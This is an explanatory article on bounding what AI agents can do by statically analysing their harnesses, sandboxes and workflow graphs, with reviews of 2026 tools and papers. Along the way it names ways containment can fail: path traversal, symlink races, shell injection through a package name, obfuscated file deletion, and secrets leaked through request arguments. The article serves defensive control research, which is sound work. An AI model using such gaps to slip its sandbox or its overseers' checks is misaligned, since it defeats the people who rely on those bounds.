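# Agent scaffolds and sandboxes as statically analysable bounds on what an AI agent can do

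## What does it mean to treat an agent's surroundings as a model of its behaviour?

An AI agent is a language model joined to ordinary software that lets it open and change files, run programs, and send requests over a network. The model is learned, and nobody can yet tell from its numerical parameters what it will do in every situation. But programmers write the surrounding software in languages with definite rules, and administrators set its permissions in files that an auditor can read. Static analysis works out what such software can do without running it. Since the model acts only through this software, the analysis gives an upper bound on the agent's possible actions, which holds whatever the model outputs. How useful the bound is depends on how tight it is and on a few assumptions about the software.

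### From text to action

A language model on its own produces only text. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026) calls the program that turns this text into action a "harness"; other writers call it a "scaffold". The harness sends the model the task and the conversation so far, reads the reply, carries out the actions it specifies, sends back the results, and repeats the cycle until the work is done. Each action is specified by a tool call, which is text in an agreed format that names a tool and supplies its arguments, such as "read file" and a path. The harness parses the call, and its permission layer determines whether the call may run, sometimes after asking a person. If the call is allowed, the harness either does the work itself or starts a new process. That process usually runs in a sandbox, a restricted environment in which the operating system limits the files and network addresses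 the process can reach.

Joshi writes that the model's reply "is a request, not a decision". In Joshi's design, the model is therefore untrusted, and so is everything it reads, including web pages, project files and messages from other agents.

Agents differ a good deal in how much their surroundings restrict them. In *Inside the Scaffold*, Rombaut (2026) read the source code of 13 open coding agents and found that they had between 0 and 37 tools. Yet wherever the model steers the work, it can read, search, edit and execute code. One agent, mini-swe-agent, does all of this with a single tool that passes shell commands to the operating system. Three of the 13 run commands directly in the user's own shell with no sandbox, while five use a Docker container, a common kind of sandbox that gives the processes inside it a separate view of files and network. Even an unsandboxed agent with a shell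 has an upper bound on what it can do, but that bound is roughly everything the user's account can do.

An analyst has to derive the bound from the code that executes a call, because what runs may differ from the text the model wrote. In *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) examined 47,828 shell calls from production sessions of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Among the calls that carried code, escape sequences or long text, the agent's shell tool altered 12.0% before they ran. Where it altered backslashes, the wrong action ran without any reported error in 80.7% of cases.

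### A running example

Suppose a coding agent has to repair a program in the directory /work. Its harness offers four tools. The harness runs the two file tools itself, after checking the path, and starts the other two inside a container. The container can write only to /work, and its network rules allow connections to only one address, an internal mirror, which is a company server that holds copies of public software packages. The agent's only other network route is the harness's own connection to the model.

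| Tool | What the surroundings permit | What sets the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Read a file | Any path under /work | The path check in the harness |
| Write a file | Any path under /work, with any content | The path check in the harness |
| Run the tests in /work | Any program whatever | The container's file and network settings |
| Fetch a package | Any request that the mirror accepts | The container's network rules |

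The entry for the tests is broad because the agent can write a test file and then run it. Permission to run the tests is therefore permission to run arbitrary code. An analyst cannot tell from the harness what that code will do, and only the container limits what it can do.

Suppose the agent's owner fears that the agent will write a file outside /work or connect to an address other than the mirror's.

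### The arbitrary chooser

The analyst replaces the AI model with an arbitrary chooser, which may return any text at each step, and then works out what the remaining code permits.

*Self-Programmed Execution for Language-Model Agents* (2026) has a compact notation for this. The agent has a state *s*, which includes the conversation so far. The harness derives a prompt *p*(*s*) from the state, receives a completion *c* from the set *C* of possible completions, and moves to a new state *h*(*s*, *c*), where *h* is a fixed, deterministic function. The model is represented only by a map *M* from prompts to probabilities over completions, and the paper's formal results hold for every *M*. An analyser that uses the arbitrary chooser follows *h*(*s*, *c*) for every *c* in *C*, including those that a particular model would never produce. *C* is enormous, but the harness treats most of its members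 alike. A reply that contains no valid tool call accesses no file, and two write calls differ only in path and content, so the analyser can handle replies in large groups.

Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova (2026) make the same assumption in *Language-Based Agent Control*, where they represent the model as a "completely arbitrary" function that returns programs. *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (2026) also applies it to random numbers, clock times, human advisers' answers and the order in which simultaneous proposals arrive. The running example needs this wider assumption because the agent's next step may depend on what the mirror returns or whether a test passes, and the analyst cannot predict either.

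The drawback is that the analysis ignores everything known about the model's training, habits and refusals. An agent whose model has never deleted a file gets the same bound as one whose model deletes files whenever it can, and the bound includes many actions that the agent will never take.

### Which claims carry over

Call a change or communication outside the model an *effect*, and the sequence of effects in one run a *trace*. A short trace of the coding agent might be: read /work/app.py, write /work/app.py, start the tests, connect to the mirror. Let *T* be the reachable behaviour, the set of all traces that the deployed system could produce, and let *B* be the bound, the set of traces that the analyser computes. The requirement on the analyser is

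*T* ⊆ *B*,

that is, every trace in *T* is also in *B*. For the coding agent, *B* contains every sequence, of any length, built from reads and writes under /work, reads of the container's own system files, arbitrary computation, and connections to the mirror.

Let *Bad* be the set of traces that contain a write outside /work or a connection to some other address. Inspection shows that *B* and *Bad* have no traces in common. *T* and *Bad* therefore have none in common either, because every trace in *T* is also in *B*. This conclusion doesn't require listing *T* or knowing anything about the model. Cousot's *Abstract Interpretation in a Nutshell* contrasts this method with testing, which examines only some of the possible runs and so can always miss a bad one. Even if a thousand trial runs of the coding agent are harmless, the other traces in *T* remain unexamined.

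*Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) defines a trace property as a set *P* of acceptable traces, which a system satisfies when its own set of traces *T* is a subset of *P*. Since the bound *B* contains every trace in *T*, the system satisfies any trace property for which *B* ⊆ *P*. Rules about order are trace properties too. One of the paper's examples forbids any network write after a file read. The bound for the coding agent does not establish this rule, because nothing in the set-up stops the agent from reading a file and then contacting the mirror.

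Several claims people would like to make about agents either hold for *B* but do not carry over to *T*, or do not hold for *B* at all.

The claim that the agent will finish concerns all traces, so it would carry over if it were true of *B*. It is false of *B* because the chooser may ask to read the same file for ever, which gives *B* endless traces even if the real model always stops. Grumberg (2022), in *2-Valued and 3-Valued Abstraction-Refinement in Model Checking*, illustrates the difficulty with a traffic light that passes from red to green to yellow and back to red. Merging green and yellow into a single state, "go", creates a loop from "go" to itself, so the simplified description permits a light that never returns to red, although the real light always does. The usual remedy for an agent is a step limit in the harness, which Joshi sets at about 100. Even that needs checking, because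 a path through the code may skip the counter, a failure that Joshi lists among the known ones. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026) describes a static analysis that looks for feedback loops that can repeatedly trigger costly or state-changing actions without an effective limit. Conversely, Cousot warns that claims that something good will eventually happen are too often true of the description and false of the program. A description of the coding agent would mislead in this way if it omitted the possibility that a package download hangs.

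The presence of a trace in *B* is no evidence that the actual model *can* produce it. For example, *B* contains a trace in which the agent repairs the program perfectly, because an arbitrary chooser could type the right patch by luck. *B* also doesn't show what the agent is *likely* to do, because it is a set and assigns no probabilities. A disastrous trace in *B* might occur daily or never.

Claims that compare one run with another fail less obviously. Clarkson and Schneider describe a system that may output 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit. Its possible outputs are the same whatever the secret is, so it satisfies a policy that outputs should not depend on the secret. But a system that always outputs the secret violates that policy, even though its behaviour is a subset of the first system's. The same problem arises with the coding agent. *B* lets the agent request any package name whatever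 the files in /work contain, so names and files look unconnected, but a particular model could still spell out a file's contents in the names it requests. Averages over runs are no more reliable, because the mean over a large set of runs is a poor guide to the mean over the ones that occur.

### Soundness, precision and the impossibility of exact answers

An analysis is *sound* if its bound includes everything reachable, and *precise* to the degree that the bound contains little else. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since the set of all conceivable traces is a sound bound for every agent, but that bound is useless. It is harder to find a sound bound that excludes something of interest.

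If *B* contains a bad trace, the analyser raises an alarm. The alarm is false if *T* contains no such trace. Suppose the coding agent's harness allowed only packages from an approved list, but the analyser did not track the list's contents. It would have to assume that any name might reach the mirror, and it would report unapproved packages that the harness in fact blocks. As Barke and Murali (2026) point out in *Agents as Software*, an alarm means only that the configuration permits a bad run, not that one has happened. An analyst can often remove a false alarm by refining the description. In the procedure that Grumberg presents, the analyser checks whether the real system could produce the offending trace and, if not, splits the merged states that made it appear possible, such as green and yellow in the traffic light example.

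Rice's theorem, which the logician Henry Rice published in 1953, is the obstacle to computing *T* exactly and so avoiding all false alarms. It concerns properties of what programs compute, rather than how they are written. Unless all programs have such a property or none do, no algorithm can decide correctly, for every program, whether the program has it. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (Franco and Gershenson, 2026) applies this to agents with a simple construction. An agent first runs a harmless program *p* and, if *p* stops, asks to run a dangerous program *q*. Predicting whether the agent will ask for *q* requires knowing whether *p* stops, which is the halting problem, and no algorithm solves that in general.

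Franco and Gershenson conclude that no guardrail can block exactly the programs that behave like a given dangerous one. A list of approved tools has the same limit if it includes an interpreter, because the dangerous program can then be passed as data to an approved tool. The problem becomes decidable if context length, stored values and running time have fixed limits and danger is defined in a way that a program can check. It is still PSPACE-complete, so no efficient general method is known.

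The theorems in that paper are weaker against bounds of this kind than its title suggests. They rule out a method that gives the right answer for every agent, which a sound analyser does not attempt. For the agent that runs *p* and then *q*, it reports that the agent *may* run *q*, without deciding whether *p* halts. The drawback, as before, is that some safe agents are not certified. Franco and Gershenson prove that this is true of any certification method that never passes an unsafe agent, and the safe agents it fails to pass include one that makes the same harmless request at every step. Their notion of danger also concerns which function a program computes, whereas a sandbox restricts effects. However the coding agent disguises *q* when it writes and runs it, the container's rules still allow only one network address. An interpreter lets the agent get around a list of approved programs,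 but it does not let the agent reach any more addresses.

A more practical worry is that few analysers in use are sound. *In Defense of Soundiness*, a manifesto by researchers in program analysis, reports that no realistic whole-program tool was known to avoid deliberately unsound choices. Such a tool may, for example, treat JavaScript's `eval`, which runs a piece of text as code, as though it did nothing. That is tolerable in a bug finder, but an argument for containment would then leave out code that the agent writes and runs through `eval`. The manifesto asks authors to state such omissions openly, and *ACaM* (2026), an analysis that derives the powers of an agent's tools from their source code, does so. It excludes agents that contain code that modifies itself after deployment, native or remote components whose code cannot be inspected, or code that defeats analysis through obfuscation,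 reflection or construction at run time.

### Four assumptions

The proof that *T* contains no bad trace took *T* ⊆ *B* and the choice of *Bad* for granted. Together, these rest on four assumptions.

1. Every effect passes through the analysed layer, a property that security engineers call complete mediation. A second network connection that the analyst overlooked would break it, and so would a remote tool that acts from some other machine. People can be such a route as well: Franco and Gershenson discuss a chatbot that passes a harmful instruction to a reader, who then carries it out.

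2. The running settings are the analysed ones. Barke and Murali observe that an agent may revise its own memory, instructions or generated code during a run. Rombaut found that Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent, rebuilds its list of tools before every request to the model and gives the model a tool for requesting wider sandbox access in mid-session. An analysis of the starting configuration covers such an agent only if it also covers every configuration that the agent can reach from there.

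3. The enforcing software works as specified. This takes in the operating system, the container software, the network filter and any part of the harness whose behaviour the analyst took from its documentation. When Joshi applied a 30-item checklist to a harness of Joshi's own making, 11 items held, 14 did not and 5 went untested. One harness, assessed by its builder, proves little about others, but it is a reason to analyse the code instead of the design.

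4. The list of bad effects includes the harm feared. Barke and Murali imagine a rule about which emails an agent may answer, stated in terms of reading and sending mail. An agent that reads a message, leaks a password and then sends a proper reply satisfies the rule, because the rule's vocabulary has no word for the leak. They suggest reversing the default, so that anything not expressly allowed counts as a violation.

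A bypass, a changed setting or a software flaw can put a trace into *T* that is missing from *B*, and the proof then fails. If the list of harms is incomplete, the proof still holds, but the agent can cause an unlisted harm while staying within *B*.

The main attraction of the approach is that none of the four assumptions concerns how able the model is. A stronger model in the same harness and sandbox still returns some completion from *C*, and the analyser has already followed every completion in *C*. The stronger model may well succeed at things in *B* that a weaker model tried and failed to do, so *T* can grow, but only as far as *B*. Experiments by Zhou and colleagues show the contrast with safeguards that rely on the model's own conduct. They tested four models against prompt injections, which are instructions that an attacker hides in material the agent reads. On their own, the models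 resisted between 57.8% and 84.5% of the attacks. When the surrounding software enforced a policy on their actions, all four resisted every attack, but the share of tasks completed fell from between 67% and 76% to between 40% and 48%.

Greater ability does matter to the assumption about enforcing software, because a more able model is more likely to find a flaw in the container. If it finds one, the bound was already false for the weaker model, even though that model never produced a trace that refuted it, because the arbitrary chooser could have typed the same exploit on the first day.

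## How can an analyser compute the effects that harness code allows?

The limits on the coding agent's four tools came from reading its harness by eye. An analyser can derive them from the source code by abstract interpretation, a method that Patrick and Radhia Cousot introduced in 1977. It follows the program statement by statement, as a computer would, but works on descriptions that each cover many values. With the details left out, the coding agent's harness runs this loop:

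```
history = [task]
step = 0
while step < 100:
    call = parse(ask_model(history))
    result = "refused"
    if call.tool == "read" and inside_work(call.path):
        result = read_file(call.path)
    elif call.tool == "write" and inside_work(call.path):
        result = write_file(call.path, call.content)
    elif call.tool == "test":
        result = run_in_container("run-tests")
    elif call.tool == "fetch":
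        result = run_in_container("fetch", call.package)
    history = history + [result]
    step = step + 1
```

### Summaries of values

The analyser needs a way to summarise each kind of value in the program. For agent software, *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (Metere, 2026) uses patterns for file paths and network hosts, and intervals for numbers. Every kind of summary includes ⊤ ("top"), which covers every value, and ⊥ ("bottom"), which covers none.

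The function `ask_model` returns whatever the arbitrary chooser picks, so its summary is ⊤ and `call.path` may be any text. But the program reaches `read_file` only if `inside_work` has returned true, so the analyser can narrow the path's summary there to /work/\*\* (any path under /work), and it records the effect (read, /work/\*\*). It handles the write tool in the same way and records (write, /work/\*\*).

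This shrinking is sound only if the summary matches what the check really does. If `inside_work` only tests whether the text begins with "/work", the correct summary is "any text that begins with /work". That includes /work/../etc/passwd, which the operating system reads as /etc/passwd, so a sound analyser correctly raises an alarm. A better check first resolves the dots and any symbolic links, which are files that redirect to another path, but its summary still holds only at the moment of the check. The tests run code that the agent wrote, and that code could keep running in the background and replace a file in /work with a link just before the harness writes to it. Metere excludes changes between approval and execution from the methods' guarantees.

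### Sets of effects

The analyser collects the effects in a set. These sets form a *lattice*, an ordered collection in which any two members have a join (⊔), the smallest member that includes both, and a meet (⊓), the largest member that both include. For sets of effects, the join is the union and the meet is the intersection. The bottom of the lattice is the empty set, and the top is the set of all effects.

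For each construct in the programming language, a rule called a transfer function gives the effects that the construct adds. The rules that matter most for a harness, largely in Metere's version, are these:

| Construct in the code | What the analyser records |
|---|---|
| `open(p, "w")` | (write, summary of `p`) |
| `requests.get(u)` | (connect, summary of `u`) |
| The branches of an `if` | The join of the branches' effects |
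| A loop | The effects of its body, recomputed until nothing changes |
| `eval` and similar constructs | ⊤ for the whole program |
| Starting another program | That program's effects if the analyser has computed them, otherwise ⊤ for that program |

If every rule covers everything its construct can do, then the result for the whole program covers everything the program can do, by induction on the program's structure. The correctness of the bound therefore depends heavily on the rules for library functions, which somebody has to write for each language. If a function has no rule, the analyser must record ⊤ for it, because recording nothing would leave any effects the function has out of the bound.

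Loops need more care, because a later round may start from values that an earlier round produced. Let *X*₀ be the summary on entry to the loop, and let *F* give the summary after one round. The analyser computes

*X*ₙ₊₁ = *X*ₙ ⊔ *F*(*X*ₙ)

until *X*ₙ₊₁ = *X*ₙ. Such a stable summary is a *fixpoint*, and it covers any number of rounds. For the harness's effects this is quick. In the second round `history` contains tool results as well as the task, but `ask_model` could already return anything in the first round, so the second adds no effect.

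The counter takes longer to stabilise. Its interval grows from [0, 0] to [0, 1] to [0, 2], and would grow forever without the limit of 100. An operator called *widening* stops this by replacing a growing summary with one large enough that it no longer grows, in this case [0, ∞). The test `step < 100` then reduces the interval inside the loop to [0, 99].

Widening can make the analysis less precise. Suppose the harness also moved old logs by adding "/old" to a path in each round, which gives /work/log, /work/log/old, /work/log/old/old and so on. A crude widening approximates these paths as "/work/log followed by any text". That includes /work/log/../../etc/passwd, so the analyser raises a false alarm. A more refined widening detects the repeated piece and produces "/work/log followed by any number of /old", which raises no alarm. Both analysers are sound, but the false alarm prevents the first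 from certifying this harness, while the second can certify it.

### Where the answer becomes "anything"

The call to `run_in_container` starts another program. Even if the analyser has the test runner's source code, the tests may be any code that the agent has written. The effect of the test tool is therefore ⊤, and joining it with the other effects makes the result for the whole harness ⊤.

The analyser can avoid this by recording where the unknown program runs. Let *K* be the set of effects that the container's settings permit. The harness's effects are then

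{(read, /work/\*\*), (write, /work/\*\*)} ⊔ (⊤ ⊓ *K*),

and ⊤ ⊓ *K* is simply *K*.

The analysis of the harness must still establish that *K* applies. Every path through the code that starts the test runner must start it inside the container, and no text from the model may reach the container's settings. In the listing, the model chooses only the package name. If `run_in_container` pasted that name into a shell command on the host, a "name" such as `x; other-program` could start a second program outside the container, where *K* does not apply. A sound analyser would detect that text with summary ⊤ reaches the host's shell, and would record the command's effects as ⊤, without limiting them by *K*.

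The result is an unordered set of possible effects, so checking a rule such as "no connection after a read" requires a description that also records their order.

### A proposed proof for agent skills

In a May 2026 preprint, Metere goes further and aims for a machine-checkable proof about a *skill*, a folder of written instructions and scripts that extends what an agent can do. Each skill has a manifest that declares a set *D* of kinds of effect, such as "read files" or "connect to the network". (Metere calls these kinds "capabilities".) The proof should show that an agent using the skill stays within *D* whatever the model does. The proof matters because once a skill has its certificate, the harness stops asking a person to confirm the irreversible actions that the manifest covers.

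Metere combines three methods, one of which analyses each script by abstract interpretation and then checks that the manifest declares every effect found. In Metere's example, a skill that summarises web pages declares network access and file reading. The analysis also finds file writing, because the script saves each page in a cache before reading it back. Checking the skill's signature or reviewing its manifest would not have revealed this.

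Another is a gate called `dispatch`, through which every tool call has to pass. The gate's input has a *refinement type*, which is an ordinary type with a condition attached, such as "an integer between 0 and 255":

dispatch : { call | kind(call) ∈ *D* } → Result

The compiler rejects harness code that passes a call to `dispatch` without first establishing the condition. It cannot examine the call itself, which arrives as text while the harness is running, so in practice the type forces the programmer to add a run-time test before `dispatch`. Metere's released code has only the run-time test. The method also assumes complete mediation, which means that the harness can reach the system only through `dispatch`. The rest of the method depends on this assumption, but Metere leaves checking it to a single inspection or a separate analyser.

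The last method is a bounded search, in which a solver looks for a session of at most *K*max tool calls where the outside world changes without a matching approved entry in the log. The model's choices are free variables in the formula, so if the solver finds no such session, the result holds for every model in sessions up to that length. Metere sets *K*max at about 100 calls because the harness already compares its log with the outside world about that often.

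Metere's composition theorem states that if all three methods succeed and the harness makes its periodic comparison, every kind of effect in every session's trace belongs to *D*. Metere calls this property containment.

The theorem is false as stated. Metere's trace includes every tool call the model makes, and the definition of containment explicitly counts refused calls. If a manifest declares only file reading and the model requests a network connection, the gate refuses the call and nothing happens, but the trace now contains an undeclared kind, so containment fails. Since an arbitrary chooser can always make such a request, only a manifest that declares every kind can satisfy the definition. The proof wrongly infers that no undeclared call appears in the trace from the premise that no undeclared call reaches the system.

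The repair is to require only that the kinds in *x*(*τ*), the part of the trace *τ* that the harness actually executed, belong to *D*. The gate keeps undeclared tool calls out of *x*(*τ*), and the script analysis does the same for the scripts' effects, so the repaired containment follows from these two methods. It doesn't need the bounded search, which supports the separate claim that the log is complete.

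Even the repaired property is too weak for the coding agent's owner. It includes the kind of each effect but not its argument, so a skill that declares file writing counts as contained whichever path it writes to. The script analysis computes paths, and a stronger definition could use them if the gate checked paths too.

The same omission invalidates a limit on leaks that Metere derives from information theory. The gate distinguishes |*D*| declared kinds plus refusal, so Metere argues that a hostile model can leak at most log₂(|*D*| + 1) bits per call, or about 3.5 bits for ten kinds. But this counts only the information in the *kind* of call. The arguments also pass through the gate, and a single package name can contain a whole password.

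The theorem also assumes a sound script analyser, which the released code does not include. Its scanners search the scripts for text patterns. They record ⊤ for `eval`, `exec`, `new Function` and dynamic imports, but Python has other ways to hide an effect. For example, `getattr(os, "re" + "move")(p)` deletes a file but doesn't match a pattern for `os.remove`. Metere suggests replacing the scanners with established engines such as Semgrep. According to its documentation, however, Semgrep is not sound, because it ignores the effects of `eval`-like functions on the program's state and makes "reasonable" assumptions where a sound tool would make worst-case ones.

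The released search scales poorly because it goes through the possible sequences of calls one by one, and there are (|*D*| + 1)^*K*max of them. With ten kinds and eight calls that is about 2.1 × 10⁸, which Metere considers feasible. With ten kinds and the intended 100 calls it is more than 10¹⁰⁴. The worked example's result for 100 calls comes from a solver that the default release leaves out.

A sound analyser, a solver and a definition that includes arguments could close all these gaps. The method would still not cover coding agents, because Metere advises against seeking the certificate for any skill that has to run arbitrary code.

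### Why practical analysers give up soundness

Recording ⊤ for every unclear construct is sound, but it makes the result useless for many real programs. Python and JavaScript libraries often look up functions by name or load code while they run, and a single such construct can turn the result for a whole program into "anything". A developer looking for bugs then gets an alarm about everything, so tool builders usually prefer to let the tool miss some behaviour.

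In 2015 *In Defense of Soundiness* named this practice and treated it as a legitimate engineering choice. Smaragdakis, a co-author, explains in a set of slides that a "soundy" analysis handles most of a language soundly and deliberately mishandles a few features that experts know about, such as reflection (finding or calling code by name at run time), dynamic loading and `eval`. Smaragdakis adds that published soundness proofs don't contradict this, because they concern a restricted language without those features. The slides also point out that a sound verifier is the same thing as a bug finder that misses nothing. If a tool is known to miss bugs of some kind, its reporting no such bugs can't prove that a program has none.

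Sound analysis is a much more modest goal for someone who wants a bound on an agent. The core of a harness can be small, and its programmer can avoid reflection there by moving any code that needs it into the sandbox. The analyser then has to handle only a few thousand lines of plain code, whereas the 2015 authors were considering every Python program when they gave up on soundness.

### Tools that look for risks

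Most analysers built for agents so far are bug finders. One large study, *AGENTFLOW* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026), analyses programs written with agent frameworks, which are libraries that supply the main loop and connect models to tools. These programs are hard for ordinary analysers because much of their behaviour is implicit. A programmer writes `tools=[send_email]`, and the framework calls the function later. In one of the paper's examples, a research agent can search the web and hand its work to a second agent, which can send email. Text from a web page could end up in a message even though nothing in the source code calls the email function directly.

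AgentFlow has rules for 143 such constructs in five frameworks. It builds a graph of which agents can reach which tools and where data can flow. It reports a risk when text from a prompt can reach an agent, that agent can reach a sensitive tool, and the agent's text can enter the tool's arguments. It found such risks in 238 (4.4%) of 5,399 programs from GitHub. The sensitive tool could send data out in 129 of these, access files in 74, and run commands or code in 41. The median analysis took 14 seconds.

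Wang and colleagues then checked two samples by hand. Of 100 reported risks, 73 were real. In 25 of the other 27, the path through the program existed but AgentFlow had overestimated the danger of the tool at the end, for example because the tool could only read a database. Of 100 agents that had powerful tools but had triggered no report, nine had a risk that AgentFlow had missed. Typical causes of these misses were tools attached while the program was running and wrappers that the programmer had written around a command.

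The paper describes the graph as an over-approximation, which is true only for the constructs that AgentFlow recognises. The graph includes every call those constructs permit, whichever calls the model makes. A construct that AgentFlow does not recognise adds nothing to the graph, which is why it misses cases such as the home-made wrappers. In lattice terms, AgentFlow gives unknown code the value ⊥ (no effects), where a sound analyser would give it ⊤ (any possible effect).

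Zhang, Nian and Zhao (2026), in *AGENT AUDIT*, describe a faster scanner that covers configuration files as well as Python code. On their own benchmark of 22 samples with 42 known vulnerabilities, it found 40 and raised six false alarms. Semgrep found 10 and another general scanner, Bandit, found 11, both without false alarms. Agent Audit processes about 25,000 lines a second, partly because it follows data only within a single function, so it loses track of unsafe values that pass from one function to another.

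Agent Audit also gives each finding a confidence score and hides those below 0.30. A finding inside a tool function starts at 0.90, and the scanner multiplies the score by 0.20 if the value passes through something that looks like a safety check. Python's `isinstance` counts as such a check, though it may establish only that a path is text. The score then falls to 0.18, and the finding is hidden unless another adjustment raises it. This is a sensible way to spare developers needless warnings, but a bound has to keep every effect that the analyser can't rule out, however unlikely it seems.

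*Beyond Predefined Sinks* (Cui, 2026) surveys 67 agent repositories. Its analyser found 23,866 operations that might be sensitive, such as running a command or opening a connection. It found evidence that outside input could influence 41% of them, and a possible safeguard for 13%. Cui states that these links are evidence, not proof. The other 59% are harder to bound because the analyser found no link to outside input but could have missed one. It follows data only locally, and its treatment of JavaScript is weaker still. A sound analyser would have to assume that the model controls each of these operations until it could show otherwise.

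### Descriptions of shell commands

Many agents act mainly by running shell commands. Each command is a separate program, often available only in compiled form, so an analyser without a description of `rm` must record ⊤ even for a command that just empties one directory. People have written such descriptions by hand for only a small number of commands.

*Caruca* (Lamprou, Lazarek et al., 2025) automates the work by experiment. A language model lists a command's options and their argument types from its manual page. Caruca then generates many invocations, with up to four options each, and pairs them with file-system states in which the path is missing, a file, an empty directory or a non-empty directory. It runs every combination in a sandbox (8,749,056 of them for `rm`), records the system calls and file changes, and turns the results into rules. One rule is that plain `rm` deletes a path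 if it is a file, and another is that `rm -rf` deletes both files and directories. With these rules, an analyser can describe `rm -rf /work/dist` as a deletion under `/work/dist` instead of assuming that the command could do anything.

The descriptions were correct for 59 of 60 commands that earlier projects had described by hand. The description of `git` was wrong because Caruca doesn't create the repositories that `git` works on. Lamprou and colleagues also compared Caruca's experiments with 666,468 invocations in real shell scripts. Caruca had run 10% of these invocations verbatim. The share rises to 18% if file paths and numbers may differ, to 94% if any text argument may differ, and to 97.78% if the number of arguments may differ too.

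The jump from 18% to 94% deserves caution because, as the paper notes, text arguments aren't interchangeable for a command like `xargs`, whose argument is another command to run. If text arguments are treated as interchangeable only for commands that print or filter their text, the figure is 236,048 invocations, or about 35%.

Mined descriptions are very useful to the bug finders and optimisers for which Lamprou and colleagues intended them, but they are not sound bounds, because they generalise from a finite number of runs. Caruca's experiments include no symbolic links and don't vary the environment variables, yet GNU `tar`, for instance, takes extra options from an environment variable, including one that starts another program. High coverage of ordinary scripts also gives less assurance when an arbitrary chooser picks the commands, because it may pick invocations that nobody tested.

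### Effects of a single call

When a tool's source code is available, an analyser can also gain precision by leaving part of the check until the call arrives. *Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents* (Adam, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype of this kind built at Brown University. Its main example is a tool that writes a file and also sends usage statistics over the network, which the tool's description doesn't mention. Static analysis of the code exposes the hidden connection by producing a short list of effects: the path and the content influence a file write, and the content also influences a network write. But the path comes from the model, so its summary is ⊤, and a policy that allows writes only in the user's workspace would have to reject the tool altogether.

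Adam and colleagues therefore ask the tool's developer to replace the ordinary write with a wrapped one, which takes a policy as an extra argument and refuses any path that the policy forbids. The user's program sends a suitable policy with every call. The analyser checks that the tool contains no unwrapped effect and that no instruction can alter the policy before it reaches the wrapper, so nobody has to trust the developer to have done this properly. This narrows the effect of a call from (write, ⊤) to (write, the paths that this call's policy allows). The limit can differ from call to call.

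The researchers compared four set-ups on three scenarios, each with a harmless and a harmful version, by replaying recorded sessions.

| Set-up | Harmless versions allowed | Harmful versions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| One fixed sandbox around all tools | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Static analysis alone | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Static analysis with a policy for each call | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

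Static analysis alone made only one mistake, blocking a legitimate change to a settings file because it couldn't determine which file the tool would write. The experiment is only a demonstration, since it covered six cases that the researchers designed themselves. It also started with the right policy for each session, which in real use a person or another language model would have to write.

The prototype analyses tools written in Rust, whose strict type system makes effects easier to find. Adam and colleagues expect soundness to be much harder to achieve, and false alarms to be more common, for Python and JavaScript, the languages of many existing tools. The analysis also stops wherever a tool starts a shell command. The prototype runs such commands in a temporary layer over the file system, checks their writes when they finish, and sends their network traffic through a filter. Adam and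 colleagues also suggest analysing shell commands statically. Descriptions like Caruca's could support that for commands such as `cp` or `rm`, but not for the coding agent's test command, whose effects depend on files that the agent has yet to write.

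## Can the harness rule out forbidden sequences of actions?

Many rules about agents concern the order of actions, such as "send no message before a person has approved it". An unordered list of the effects an agent can have doesn't show whether it could break such a rule. Some harnesses fix the order of steps in their code, so an analyser can check the rule before the agent runs. Others let the model call any tool at any time, and they can enforce the rule only by keeping a record of what has already happened.

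### Workflow graphs

Frameworks such as LangGraph let a programmer lay out an agent's work as a graph. Each node is a step, such as a call to the model, a tool or a request for a person's approval, and each edge is a permitted move to another step. When several edges leave a node, the model's output or ordinary code determines which one the run follows. An analyser that uses the arbitrary chooser assumes the run may follow any of them, so its bound is the set of all paths from the start node. Some of these paths may be impossible, for example because two conditions in the code contradict each other.

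Suppose that the coding agent, after repairing the program, has to tell its users about the change, and that the harness runs this part as a fixed workflow:

start → draft → approval → send → end

The analyser turns the rule into a finite automaton, a machine that reads the events of a run one at a time and is always in one of a fixed number of states. This automaton has three states and starts in *waiting*. From there, an approval moves it to *approved* and a send moves it to *violated*. It never leaves either of those states, and other events don't change its state.

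The analyser then searches the graph and the automaton together, using the product construction. It works with pairs (*v*, *q*), where *v* is the node just reached and *q* is the automaton's state after reading that node's event. For every edge from *v* to a node *w*, it adds the pair of *w* and the automaton's next state. A graph with |*V*| nodes and an automaton with |*Q*| states have at most |*V*| · |*Q*| pairs, so the search always ends, even if loops give the graph infinitely many paths.

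Now suppose a developer adds an edge straight from "draft" to "send" for urgent messages, so that not every message has to go through "approval".

| Pair reached | Next pairs in the guarded graph | Next pairs with the shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| (start, waiting) | (draft, waiting) | (draft, waiting) |
| (draft, waiting) | (approval, approved) | (approval, approved) and (send, violated) |
| (approval, approved) | (send, approved) | (send, approved) |
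| (send, approved) | (end, approved) | (end, approved) |

In the guarded graph, the search never reaches *violated*, so every path satisfies the rule. With the shortcut, the search reaches (send, violated), and following the pairs backwards gives the path that breaks the rule: start, draft, send.

The proof for the guarded graph shows only that the run passes through the approval step. Whether a refusal stops the message depends on the code that chooses the next edge. This automaton also lets one approval cover every later message. If each message needs its own approval, a send should move the automaton from *approved* back to *waiting*.

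### Agentproof

*Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026), a tool published in March 2026, automates this search for four frameworks: LangGraph, CrewAI, AutoGen and Google ADK. An extractor for each framework converts the programmer's workflow into a common kind of graph. Agentproof then makes six structural checks:

- Every exit is reachable from the start.
- Every reachable node can lead to an exit.
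- Only exits lack outgoing edges.
- Every edge that leaves a routing node is conditional.
- The graph contains a step where a person intervenes.
- Every tool node names its tools.

A stricter version of the check for human steps can determine whether the rule about messages holds, without an automaton. It deletes the human steps from the graph and searches again. If "send" is still reachable, some path reaches it without approval.

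For other rules about order, Agentproof has a small language with seven forms. A rule can forbid an event, require one event to follow another (possibly within a number of steps, or as part of a chain), or require a condition to hold until some event. "And" and "or" combine rules. The language has no direct way to write "no send before approval", and its nearest form can miss unapproved actions. One of the test policies, labelled "deploy approval", requires an approval after each deployment and before the next. A run that deploys once and never gets approval doesn't violate this policy, because the automaton reports a violation only at a second deployment.

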